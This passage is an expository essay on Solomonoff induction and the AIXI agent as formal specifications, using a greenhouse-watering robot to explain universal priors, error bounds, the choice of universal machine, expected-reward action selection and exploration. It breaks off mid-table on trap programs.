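# Solomonoff induction as a formal specification for AI systems that act in the real world

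## What a complete specification of an acting AI has to fix

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data continues. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and averages their predictions by weight. The agent AIXI combines this with a rule for choosing actions, picking at each step the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run either of them exactly, but each is a complete mathematical definition because it determines the prediction or the action from the past data. It is much less clear whether each also completely defines a machine that does useful things in the real world, and the answer differs between parts of the definition.

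The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), who attended the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, wanted to put every mathematical problem in the form "find an input that makes this machine produce that output". Solomonoff offered a problem that did not seem to fit, which was to predict the rest of a sequence from its beginning. He circulated a solution in a 1960 technical report, and in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) he based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Hutter extended the scheme from prediction to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and gave it a book-length treatment in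 *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, restated Solomonoff's and Hutter's problems and asked how they change when the agent is a physical part of the world it has to learn about. The theory is still in use. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) turned it into a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on it to define an agent inside its world, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI, Hutter's agent, as the upper bound on a general measure of intelligence.

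### Specification and implementation

A specification states what a system should compute, and an implementation is a program that computes it in practice. For example, a specification for sorting a list requires that the output contain exactly the items of the input and that no item come before a smaller one. It doesn't state how to produce that output. One correct program tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, which a computer can try in moments, but sixty items have about 8 × 10⁸¹, a number comparable to common estimates of the atoms in the observable universe. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts two halves of the list separately and then interleaves them, also meets this specification, and it sorts sixty items in fewer than 300 comparisons.

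A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. If the sorting specification doesn't require the output to keep all the items, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and faster hardware won't fix that. If the list holds customers sorted by surname and two are named Smith, the two conditions don't determine which Smith comes first. An effective specification has no undefined part, so someone could write it as code for a computer with unlimited time and memory. For sorting, the try-every-order program is such code.

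Some definitions require more than unlimited time. For example, a program might search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. If it has run for a century without stopping, it could still stop later, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. A hypercomputer is an imagined machine with unlimited computing power that can also answer such questions where a definition requires it. Exact Solomonoff induction requires this stronger kind of hypercomputer because it averages over all programs, including some that run forever without printing anything further.

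Assuming unlimited computing power is useful mainly because it separates the difficulty of stating a problem from the difficulty of computing its solution. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of chess, which becomes trivial because a program can search every line of play to its end, and driving a car, which does not because the problem is already hard to state exactly. Hutter proposes AIXI as a mathematical definition of the whole AI problem and as a gold standard for practical programs to approach. He calls this a "formal solution", which he explains in a footnote as a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the solution. He leaves the design of practical algorithms to others.

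### The interaction loop, and a greenhouse

Hutter's agent interacts in cycles with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent then chooses its next action based on the whole history a₁o₁r₁ … aₖoₖrₖ. Its task is to maximize the total reward r₁ + … + rₘ over its lifetime of m cycles. Rewards may be rare. For a chess player, they could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

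In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and environment as two computers that share two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each computer also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. Without rewards, the model is symmetrical, and either computer could be the agent. Hutter breaks the symmetry with rewards because people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the machine what is good and what is wrong, not the reverse. The private tapes build in a strong assumption, the Cartesian boundary, that agent and world are separate and interact only through actions and percepts.

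The running example is a robot that waters a greenhouse with two beds of tomatoes, each with its own valve. The robot has a camera that covers both beds and a moisture sensor in the soil of the left one. Once an hour it chooses among four actions: both valves shut, left open, right open, or both open. Its observation is one camera image and one moisture reading. Its reward is a number between 0 and 1 that the owner sets on a phone. In the first cycle, the robot might open the left valve (a₁). An hour later it receives an image and a reading of 41 percent (o₁), along with a reward of 0.7 (r₁), which the owner set because the plants looked good. The owner wants healthy tomatoes, but the loop represents that goal only through the reward.

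### Programs, code lengths and Bayes' rule

The robot does not know in advance how its greenhouse behaves, so the definition needs a set of candidate environments. Solomonoff and Hutter represent these as programs, which are defined using Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, a machine might have two rules: in state A, write 0, step right and switch to state B; in state B, write 1, step right and switch to state A. Starting in state A, it prints 010101... without end. A universal Turing machine U reads the rule table of any Turing machine, encoded in bits, and then behaves as that machine would. Given the two rules above, U prints the same sequence. A program p is the string of bits given to U, and l(p) is its length in bits. An ordinary computer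 is close to a universal machine, but its memory is finite.

For the greenhouse, a candidate environment is a program that takes the robot's actions as input and prints percepts. One such program might raise the moisture reading by ten points whenever the left valve opens, lower it by two points otherwise, and give a reward of 1 while the reading stays between 30 and 60. It would also have to print camera images, which would make it much longer. Another program could follow the same rules until the first of May and then ignore the valves, but it would need extra bits to encode the date and the exception.

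Different programs can have the same output. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that infinitely many of them print "hello world", which is easy to believe, since a programmer can always add a useless line. The length of the shortest program for an output x is its Kolmogorov complexity:

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Their example compares two numbers of a thousand digits each. A thousand 9s have a short program, a loop that prints "9" a thousand times. For a thousand random digits, the shortest program is roughly one that contains all the digits and prints them. Among strings of the same length, K is therefore lower for those with more regularity that a program could exploit.

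To turn lengths into probabilities, we can give a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. If every string of bits counts as a program, the total weight is infinite, because the strings of each length add up to 1. The two one-bit strings weigh ½ each, the four two-bit strings weigh ¼ each, and so on. Solomonoff encountered this problem in his 1960 report and, as Gács and Vitányi describe, patched it with an additional factor that shrinks with length. A later and cleaner solution is a prefix-free code, a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their weights are ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1. The string 11 could not be in this set, because 110 begins with it.

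The weights of a prefix-free code add up to at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as bits, the probability that the record begins with a particular string of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, which is the string's weight. The record can't begin with two different strings from the code, because the shorter would then be a prefix of the longer. The weights are therefore probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so their sum can't exceed one.

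Bayes' rule updates the weight of each hypothesis by multiplying it by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the new observation, then rescaling all the weights to sum to one. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that the left valve works and 0.1 that it is stuck shut. After an hour of watering, the sensor reads "dry" 20 percent of the time if the valve works and 90 percent of the time if it is stuck. The robot opens the valve and the sensor reads "dry". The weights become 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a working valve and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a stuck one, so after rescaling, the probability of a stuck valve rises from 0.1 to 0.09/0.27, or one third. The robot uses this posterior as its prior for the next hour, and a second dry reading raises the probability to about 0.69 if the errors are independent. If a hypothesis is a program that prints one definite percept for each action,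 a single wrong percept permanently reduces its weight to zero.

Bayes' rule does not supply the starting numbers, though, and the 0.9 in the example was arbitrary. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi credits Solomonoff with a partial solution to this old problem, in which a single universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, but the universal distribution is incomputable.

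### The five parts

A designer has to settle five things to specify an AI that acts in the world. Three come from Soares: which environments count as possible, how to score an agent in each of them, and how much each environment counts toward the total. These define a problem on which one can grade any agent. A definition of the agent itself must add a fourth, the rules by which it learns and acts. The fifth is where the agent is, which Soares's own objections to the loop bring into question. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal inductive inference combined with optimal decision making, which would leave only two things to settle.

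1. Prior beliefs. Before any data come in, which environments does the agent treat as possible, and how probable is each? For the robot: do they include a leaking valve, or an owner who forgets to update the reward? Solomonoff's answer admits every computable environment and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ.
2. How the beliefs change. After a week of dry readings the robot should hold definite new probabilities, and Bayes' rule delivers them.
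3. How the agent chooses actions. Probabilities alone open no valves. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, and the horizon matters: a robot that plans one day ahead waters differently from one that plans for the harvest.
4. What counts as success. In the loop it is the sum of the rewards. For the owner it is the state of the plants.
5. How the agent relates to the world that contains it. The loop has a Cartesian boundary. The actual robot's computer sits on a shelf between the beds, warms the air around it, and stops working if a hose bursts over it. It is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about.

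*Universal Artificial Intelligence* claims that most if not all AI problems fit Hutter's framework, which reduces the conceptual problems to purely computational ones. Soares agrees that building a general intelligence would come down to approximating AIXI if agents in the real world faced the problem Hutter wrote down, but he denies that they do. He reads Hutter's loop as describing an agent that maximises sensory rewards from an environment that can affect it only through its senses, whereas an owner cares about what happens in the greenhouse, and the greenhouse can affect the computer directly. Both agree that the prior, the learning rule and the choice of action have exact definitions in Hutter's setting, though one can argue about whether those definitions are good. In 2015 Soares held that nobody had yet written down corresponding definitions for goals about the world itself or for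 an agent that the world contains.

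## Beliefs: weighing every computable explanation

Solomonoff's universal prior and Bayes' rule together cover two of the designer's five things: which environments the robot treats as possible, and what it should believe after each new reading. The method is easiest to follow when the robot only watches, so suppose the owner works the valves and the robot predicts what its camera and moisture sensor will record next.

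### One string, all programs

The rule needs its data as a single string of bits. A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels with 32 bits of colour per pixel takes about 66 million bits, and a moisture reading between 0 and 100 fits into 7. If the robot appends each hour's image and reading to those of the hour before, it has a string x that grows by about 1.6 billion bits a day. Nobody picks out the leaves or labels the images beforehand. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a sceptical computer scientist called Ashley would call it cheating if a programmer first reduced the world to a row of 1s for "the sun rose". Blaine, the enthusiast explaining the theory, wants the predictor to get the raw video.

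We can restate everyday questions as questions about how the string continues. To get the probability that the moisture falls below 30 tomorrow, we add up the probabilities of all one-day continuations that contain such a reading. A hypercomputer can go through all of the roughly 2 to the power of 1.6 billion one-day continuations because their number is finite. Using a single string imposes an order on the data. The robot's readings already have one because they arrive hour by hour, but Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, objects that a dataset of separate sequences, such as the training data of a language model, has no natural order, and that joining the sequences can add information that was in none of them, for instance if someone sorted them first.

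The universal prior of the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p with U(p) = x*

The star means that the output begins with x and may continue in any way. The sum includes p only if U needs all of p's bits to print x, which excludes programs padded with useless bits at the end. No program in the sum is then the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the total is at most one. U must also be a monotone machine, which reads its program from left to right and cannot erase what it has printed. If we choose the program's bits by tossing a fair coin, M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

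Rathmanner and Hutter derive the factor 2^(−l(p)) from indifference between strings, without assuming a preference for short programs. Suppose every string of 20 bits has the same probability. If a 5-bit program makes U print x, the other 15 bits can be anything, so 32,768 of the strings begin with that program. An 8-bit program leaves 12 bits free, so 4,096 strings begin with it. The shorter program therefore gets eight times the weight, even though all the strings are equally probable. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations.

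To predict the next bit, we divide:

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x)

Suppose the robot has seen 0101 and only two programs matter. A 5-bit program repeats 01 forever, and an 8-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 8/256 and 1/256, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. If a 0 arrives, the 8-bit program is permanently ruled out. The full rule does the same with infinitely many programs. Some print the observed string x and then nothing more, so their weight counts toward M(x) but not toward M(x0) or M(x1). The probabilities of the two next bits can therefore add up to less than one, which makes M a semimeasure. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x) restores ordinary probabilities.

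### Hypotheses that leave room for chance

A moisture sensor is noisy, and a program that prints one definite string has to contain all the noise. It seems more natural to let a hypothesis be a program that assigns probabilities. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After m 1s and n 0s it gives another 1 a probability of (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), so after four 1s and one 0 it gives 5/7. The second form of the universal prior mixes all such hypotheses:

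ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

Here ν ranges over every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that does so. A hypothesis that gave more probability to a different observation no longer has to be discarded. It loses weight according to how improbable it made the actual observation, as the hypothesis that the valve worked did when the sensor read "dry".

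M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, meaning that for every string x, each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. A fair coin is the simplest case. Suppose U reacts to the four bits 1001 by copying the rest of its input to the output. Then 1001 followed by x is a program that prints x. If x has n bits, this program's weight is 2⁻⁴ × 2⁻ⁿ, which is 2⁻⁴ times the probability that a fair coin gives to x. For any other ν, the machine can read the extra bits as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, divide that interval among the possible strings in proportion to their probabilities under ν, and print the string whose piece contains the fraction. A string with a probability of one in a thousand then needs about ten extra bits. The programs in M therefore reproduce the entire mixture, up to a constant factor. Conversely, M is itself a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, by running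 more and more programs for longer and longer, so M is one of the hypotheses in ξ and has a positive weight there.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a sharper result, a representation theorem. Letting U range over the universal monotone machines gives exactly the same set of priors as letting the weights in ξ range over the computable weightings of all the hypotheses. So choosing a machine and choosing prior weights are the same decision. The theorem also weakens the case for Occam's razor. We could feed the machines biased bits, or bits from almost any other computable random source, and still get the same set of priors, although equally long programs would no longer have equal weight. Sterkenburg concludes that the preference for short programs is one way of writing these priors down, and that the priors predict well because of a different property, dominance.

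### How much error the rule allows

Dominance takes one line to prove. Let μ be the process that really generates the data. The sum ξ(x) has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as the term for μ:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x

A predictor's log loss on a bit is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of ½ gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 percent gives about 6.6 bits. The universal mixture's losses over a whole string x add up to −log₂ ξ(x), and by dominance this total exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits. The argument doesn't assume that μ is the true process, and Young and Sterkenburg both show that a bound of this kind holds against every computable predictor on every string. Arbital applies the bound to a newborn child, treating the brain's innate wiring as a 75-megabyte program. Over a lifetime, the mixture's total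 loss can exceed the child's by at most 75 megabytes, about the size of nine of the robot's camera images.

Solomonoff published a bound on the probabilities themselves in 1978. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give, it is

Σₜ E[ Σ_b (M(b | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(b | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + constant

where b is 0 or 1, t counts the bits, and E is the average over strings that μ generates. In outline, the proof goes as follows.

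1. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every x, so its average over all strings of n bits is too.
2. The ratio for n bits is a product of n ratios, one for each bit, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The average of each term is a relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another.
3. For a single bit, relative entropy is never smaller than the sum of the squared differences between the two sets. The expected squared errors over n bits therefore add up to at most K(μ) ln 2.
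4. This limit does not depend on n, so it holds for an endless sequence. Replacing ξ by M only adds the constant.

An infinite sum of squared errors can stay finite only if the errors shrink toward zero, so M's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Suppose the shortest program for the greenhouse, including the camera, had ten million bits. Ignoring the constant, the total squared error would be at most about 6.9 million. Each prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to this total, so the expected number of such misses over the whole future is at most about 350 million. That is a little more than the number of bits in five camera images, and the robot takes 24 images a day.

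This is a strong guarantee for so weak an assumption, but it limits only the total error. The errors could all come in the first five hours or not until next spring. If the valves stop working on the first of May, a program without that exception is shorter and predicts just as well until then, so M will mostly follow it until it fails. Even for a sequence of all 1s, the error does not fall steadily. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, the probability of a 0 after n 1s is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, so it is higher when n is easy to describe. M assigns a slightly higher probability to an exception after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093. The bound also treats all bits alike, whether they belong to a pixel in the corner or to a reading on which the plants' survival depends. That matters if some of the weighted programs contain minds with reasons to err at a chosen moment.

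The bound applies to the predictions of the whole weighted sum and does not guarantee an explanation. The program with the most weight need not have a part that corresponds to the valve, the soil or the tomatoes. An owner who inspected that program to learn why the left bed is dry might find a few million bits of code with nothing to show what any of it represents.

### The 99 percent rule against the fair coin

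A calculation with two hypotheses shows how the mixture recovers from a bad start. The example is adapted from Arbital, which uses Laplace's rule instead of the fair coin and rounds the figures. Suppose the hypothesis "each bit is 1 with 99 percent probability" takes 1 bit to encode, and "fair coin" takes 200 bits. Before any data, the 99 percent rule has 2¹⁹⁹ times the weight of the fair coin. The data then contain as many 0s as 1s.

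Each 1 favours the 99 percent rule by a factor of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each 0 favours the coin by a factor of 0.5/0.01 = 50. One 1 and one 0 together shift the odds toward the coin by a factor of 50/1.98, about 25, which is 4.66 bits, or 2.33 bits per symbol. The rule starts with a 199-bit advantage, and 199/2.33 is about 85.4, so the coin becomes more probable after 86 symbols. After 100 symbols, the odds favour the coin by about 16 billion to one. By the dominance bound, the mixture can never lose more than 200 bits to the fair coin, and it incurs nearly all of that loss in the first 86 symbols, while it still follows the wrong hypothesis.

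A high starting weight for a bad hypothesis does little lasting harm, but a very low weight for all the good ones does more. If "fair coin" took two billion bits to specify and no other decent hypothesis were shorter, the 99 percent rule would stay dominant for about 860 million symbols, or five and a half months at 60 symbols a second. If every alternative took 10¹⁰⁰ bits, the change would not come within a human lifetime. Bayes' rule works the same way in each case. Only the lengths of the hypotheses change, and those depend on the machine U.

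### The choice of machine

The definition of M contains U as a free parameter, and there are infinitely many universal machines. The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine U can run the programs of another machine V if it first reads an interpreter for V. If the interpreter has c bits, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) M_V(x)

for every x. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the data, so as the string grows, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to nothing. If a computable process generates the data, M_U and M_V also converge to the same predictions with probability one.

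Sterkenburg thinks this guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. The theorem applies to two fixed machines as the data grow, but in practice we have to choose the machine, and the robot has only the data it has collected so far. Depending on which two machines we pick, the complexities of a given string can differ by any amount, and the ratio of its probabilities can be arbitrarily large. For any two of these priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, even with unlimited data.

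Suppose one machine has a 2-bit program for "0 forever" and a 30-bit program for "ten 0s, then 1s forever", and a second machine swaps the two codes. Considering only these programs, after ten 0s the first machine gives odds of 2²⁸ to 1, about 270 million to one, that the next bit is 0, and the second gives the same odds that it is 1. The eleventh bit shows which prediction was right. But the switch could instead come after a thousand bits or a trillion, and however many 0s the robot has seen, some universal machine has a very short program in which the switch is still to come. Less contrived machines are biased too. A commenter on Wei Dai's post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* suspects that Turing machines favour discrete cellular automata over physics with continuous fields, and that English as a base language would favour explanations involving minds.

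Blaine replies that no theory of reasoning can prevent people from undermining their own reasoning, but a good one makes it obvious when they are about to. Someone who wants the 99 percent rule to survive has to present a machine on which every sensible alternative is enormously long, and everyone else can see how contorted that machine is. Ashley objects that such people will call their machine simple and produce another machine on which it has a short code. Blaine answers that evidence can still overturn their choice, provided they give other people's choice of machine some chance of being better. If that chance is at least 2^(−1,000,000), a million bits of evidence is enough. This works against stubbornness, but it assumes that there is time to collect the evidence.

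*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, the obvious choice that people would converge on, selected to keep the constants in the theorems small. Anyone who prefers another language can add an interpreter for it to their starting information. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts a statement as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. This removes the arbitrariness of choosing a machine and keeps limiting results, such as the probability of another 1 approaching certainty as the run of 1s grows. But it also removes nearly everything the robot could use, because no particular probability for the next reading is the same on all machines.

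Young shows that averaging over all the machines does not avoid the need to choose one. The average needs weights, and for any weighting the theory allows, the result is again a Solomonoff prior on some single machine, so choosing the weights takes the place of choosing the machine.

Solomonoff induction does not yet fully determine the robot's beliefs, because its definition leaves the choice of machine open, just as the sorting specification leaves open which of two customers named Smith comes first. Writing down one particular machine, rule by rule, removes the ambiguity completely. Either order of the Smiths is acceptable, but the choice of machine affects what the robot believes for as long as its data are limited, and none of the theorems gives a reason to prefer one machine over another. The difference is probably minor for a passive predictor that uses a plain machine and receives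 billions of bits a day, since an interpreter between two ordinary programming languages is tiny by comparison. The choice matters more for an agent that acts on its beliefs, because a bad prior can keep it from ever making the observation that would correct that prior.

### Approximations that never agree

No program can compute M's predictions, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computable predictor could replace them, based on an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its prediction at each step and appending a bit to which it gave a probability of at most ½. The predictor's code plus a few lines makes a short program that generates this sequence exactly, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never does better than guessing on it. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore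 can't be computable itself.

The usual response to the prior's incomputability is to approximate it, for example by running only programs up to some length and stopping each after some number of steps. In 2023 the philosopher Neth pointed out that this response conflicts with the usual defense of the prior's dependence on the machine U, which is that the priors for all choices of U converge. The convergence results do not carry over to the computable approximations. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations can rule out different sequences, so they may disagree forever on the same data. We could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would exclude some computable patterns before seeing any data, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

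A defender can answer that the approximations are only calculating tools, like a rounded value of π, and that M still gives the agent's real beliefs. Neth doubts that a physical machine can meaningfully have an incomputable prior, since everything it represents and does comes from a computable process. Sterkenburg argues further that any computable method already in use counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and cut-off. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out none of these methods, and any argument for one machine over another will look like an ordinary argument about which assumptions suit the data.

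These objections are strongest against the idea that engineers can use M to decide which learning method to build. They are weaker against M as a specification, because a specification may describe something that no physical computer can do. A hypercomputer of the required kind could compute M exactly, and the convergence results would hold. Neth's dilemma then reduces to the earlier problem that someone has to choose the universal machine, and the choice affects predictions in the short run.

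### Worlds that no program generates

The error bound assumes that μ is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg considers it a real assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai worries that assuming a computable world rules out possibilities we would otherwise consider. Suppose a visitor claims to have a box that can correctly tell whether any given program will ever stop. We would give the claim a small probability and raise it if the box passed test after test. But no program can do this, so no hypothesis in M corresponds to the claim, and its probability is zero from the start. We could enlarge the set of hypotheses by describing them in a stronger logical language, but Dai replies that a similar problem would recur. By Tarski's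 theorem, no sufficiently strong language can define truth for its own sentences, so no hypothesis in the new language could describe a box that decides the truth of every sentence in that language.

Dai's second argument, modelled on Berry's paradox, concerns the smallest integer to which a given prior P over the integers assigns less than some absurdly tiny probability. That description is short, so a prior that favours simple things should not make the integer so improbable, yet P does by construction. A commenter answers that the description gives no way to compute the integer, so it would not qualify as short under Solomonoff induction. Dai asks how we can be sure that no unknown physics would let someone build a device that finds the integer. Another commenter suggests that, in that case, we should extend the word "computable" to cover whatever the device can do.

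Dai also asks whether the rule might be good enough anyway, and for prediction it largely is. The bound on log loss holds for every string, including one that contains the answers of the visitor's box, so no computable predictor can beat M by more than a constant. M can even learn to rely on the box. If the box outputs that a program will stop and the robot later sees it stop, the earlier bit matches the later one, and a short program can express that pattern. But M cannot contain the belief that the box is also right about the cases nobody ever gets to check. This does not make its predictions of sensor readings worse, though it could matter to an agent whose goals depend on those cases.

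### Good reasoning inside the programs

Near the end of Yudkowsky's dialogue, Ashley raises a different doubt. She explains gravity, or her mother's behavior, using parts that she can reuse in other explanations, but the formula for M has no notion of parts. Blaine points out that the sum contains a program that reasons exactly as she does, and that M will give it more weight if it predicts well. Ashley compares this to natural selection, which produced human intelligence although population genetics doesn't explain how intelligence works. Similarly, a rule that favors good reasoners need not state the principles of good reasoning. Blaine accepts that Solomonoff induction may be something that "bootstraps to good epistemology" without being all of it, and adds that the formula also lacks the distinction between logical and empirical statements.

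This concession matters little to someone who only wants forecasts, because the error bound holds however the programs in the sum arrive at their predictions. It matters more if we want to know what the robot believes. M determines a probability for every possible image and moisture reading, but "the left valve is stuck" is not a string of sensor bits. To get a probability for it, someone would first have to specify which programs count as describing a greenhouse with a stuck left valve.

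## Decisions: choosing actions by expected reward

While the owner works the valves, the robot has only one future to predict. Once it works them itself, it has to compare four futures, one for each action, and it will see only one of them. The hypotheses therefore have to be programs that read actions and print percepts again, not programs that print a fixed string. With eₖ for the percept oₖrₖ of cycle k, the universal prior becomes

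ξ(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), summed over the programs p with U(p, a₁…aₖ) = e₁…eₖ*

A program has to print e₁ before it reads a₂, and so on, so no percept can depend on a later action.

The double bar separates percepts from actions. Only percepts have probabilities; actions are inputs and never count as evidence. Suppose the robot has watched the owner for a summer and learned that she opens the left valve when the soil is dry. For anyone watching her, an open valve is evidence of dry soil. If the robot treated its own choices the same way, deciding to open the valve would raise its probability that the soil is dry, and deciding to keep it shut would lower it. A robot rewarded for moist soil would then have a reason to leave the valve shut. AIXI can't make this mistake, because only the percept that follows an action can change a program's weight. AIXI therefore has no beliefs about what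 it will do next, unlike some later agents that also predict their own actions.

### The AIXI formula

Hutter reaches the action rule in two steps. He first assumes that the agent knows the true probabilities μ with which its environment responds. The best policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history, then follows from standard decision theory. He then replaces the unknown μ with ξ, because ξ's predictions converge to μ's. The result is

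aₖ = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where "arg max" picks the action with the largest value. It is easiest to read from the right.

1. Take one complete future, meaning a particular choice of every action and percept up to cycle m. The factor ξ adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce what the robot has seen so far and would continue with exactly these percepts if it took these actions.
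2. Multiply this weight by the total reward in that future.
3. Add the results for all possible last percepts eₘ. This averages over what the robot might see.
4. Keep the last action aₘ that gives the largest sum. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 for cycle m − 1, and so on back to the present.

The sums and maxima alternate because the robot will have seen eₖ before it chooses aₖ₊₁. Its plan can therefore contain conditions, such as opening the left valve at noon only if the eleven o'clock reading is below 30. An average needs conditional probabilities, which we would get by dividing by ξ of the history so far. The formula omits this division because the divisor is the same for every action and so doesn't change the choice. Step 1 applies Bayes' rule implicitly, by dropping from the sum any program that has printed a wrong percept.

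*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. The paper also proposes AIQI, an alternative without a model of the environment. AIQI works with the total reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The formula stops at cycle m, and the choice of m matters. Hutter's example is an agent that plays chess and gets a reward only when it wins. If it maximizes only the next reward, it plays very badly, and it would still play badly if it also got small rewards for capturing pieces. For a robot with no fixed lifetime, the usual approach is to multiply the reward of cycle t by a discount weight γₜ, using weights whose sum is finite. Geometric discounting uses γₜ = γᵗ, with γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, all but 1 percent of the weight falls within the next 44 cycles, so a robot that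 acts hourly would give little weight to anything beyond the day after tomorrow. To cover the three months until harvest, it needs a γ of about 0.998. With weights of 1/t², the horizon grows with the robot's age. At cycle t, half of the remaining weight lies beyond the next t cycles, so a robot that has run for a year gives as much weight to everything after the coming year as to the coming year itself.

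*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and percepts, and discount weights with a finite sum. Under these conditions an optimal policy always exists, though two actions can tie. Someone still has to choose the machine U, the discount weights and a rule for breaking ties before AIXI determines what the robot does, although Hutter presented it in 2003 as a theory without adjustable parameters. U is the most difficult of these to choose. The tie-breaking rule matters little, since tied actions have the same expected reward, and the discount weights can reasonably be left to the owner because they express how much she cares about later harvests.

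### Two valves

Suppose the robot can open exactly one valve each hour. Valve A always gives a reward of 0.5. Only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12 bits. Valve B always gives 0 according to the shorter program and always gives 1 according to the longer one. Their weights, 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², are in a ratio of four to one, so they normalize to 0.8 and 0.2. Programs that print camera images would be far longer, but only the difference in length affects the ratio.

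If the robot uses A for all m hours, it gets 0.5m. If it tries B first, the first reward shows which program is right. With probability 0.2 it gets 1 and stays with B, for a total of m. With probability 0.8 it gets 0 and uses A for the remaining m − 1 hours. The expected total is

0.2 × m + 0.8 × 0.5(m − 1) = 0.6m − 0.4

Trying B first is worth more than staying with A, which is worth 0.5m, when the number of hours left, m, is greater than 4. With four hours left, both plans are worth 2. With five, trying B first is worth 2.6 and staying with A is worth 2.5. Under geometric discounting with no end date, trying B first is better when the discount factor γ is above 0.75.

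Trying B is exploration, which means giving up expected reward now for information that may bring more later. The formula has no separate term for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* says that AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows. How much it explores depends on the prior. If the program in which B gives 1 has n bits instead of 12, the robot tries B only when m is greater than 2^(n−10), so each extra bit doubles the horizon it needs. At 30 bits, it needs more than a million hours, or about 120 years. Waiting doesn't help. Both programs predict the rewards from A perfectly, so their weights stay at their starting values until the robot tries B.

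We now add a third program, on which A still gives 0.5 but using B once ends all reward forever, perhaps because it bursts the water main. If this trap program has normalized weight h, the other two share the remaining 1 − h in the same ratio as before, so trying B first is worth (1 − h)(0.6m − 0.4).

| Length of the trap program | Its weight h | Shortest horizon at which the robot tries B |
|---|---|---|
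| no such program | 0 | 5 hours |
| 14 bits | 1/21 | 6 hours |
| 13 bits | 1/11 | 9 hours |
| 12 bits | 1/6 | none |

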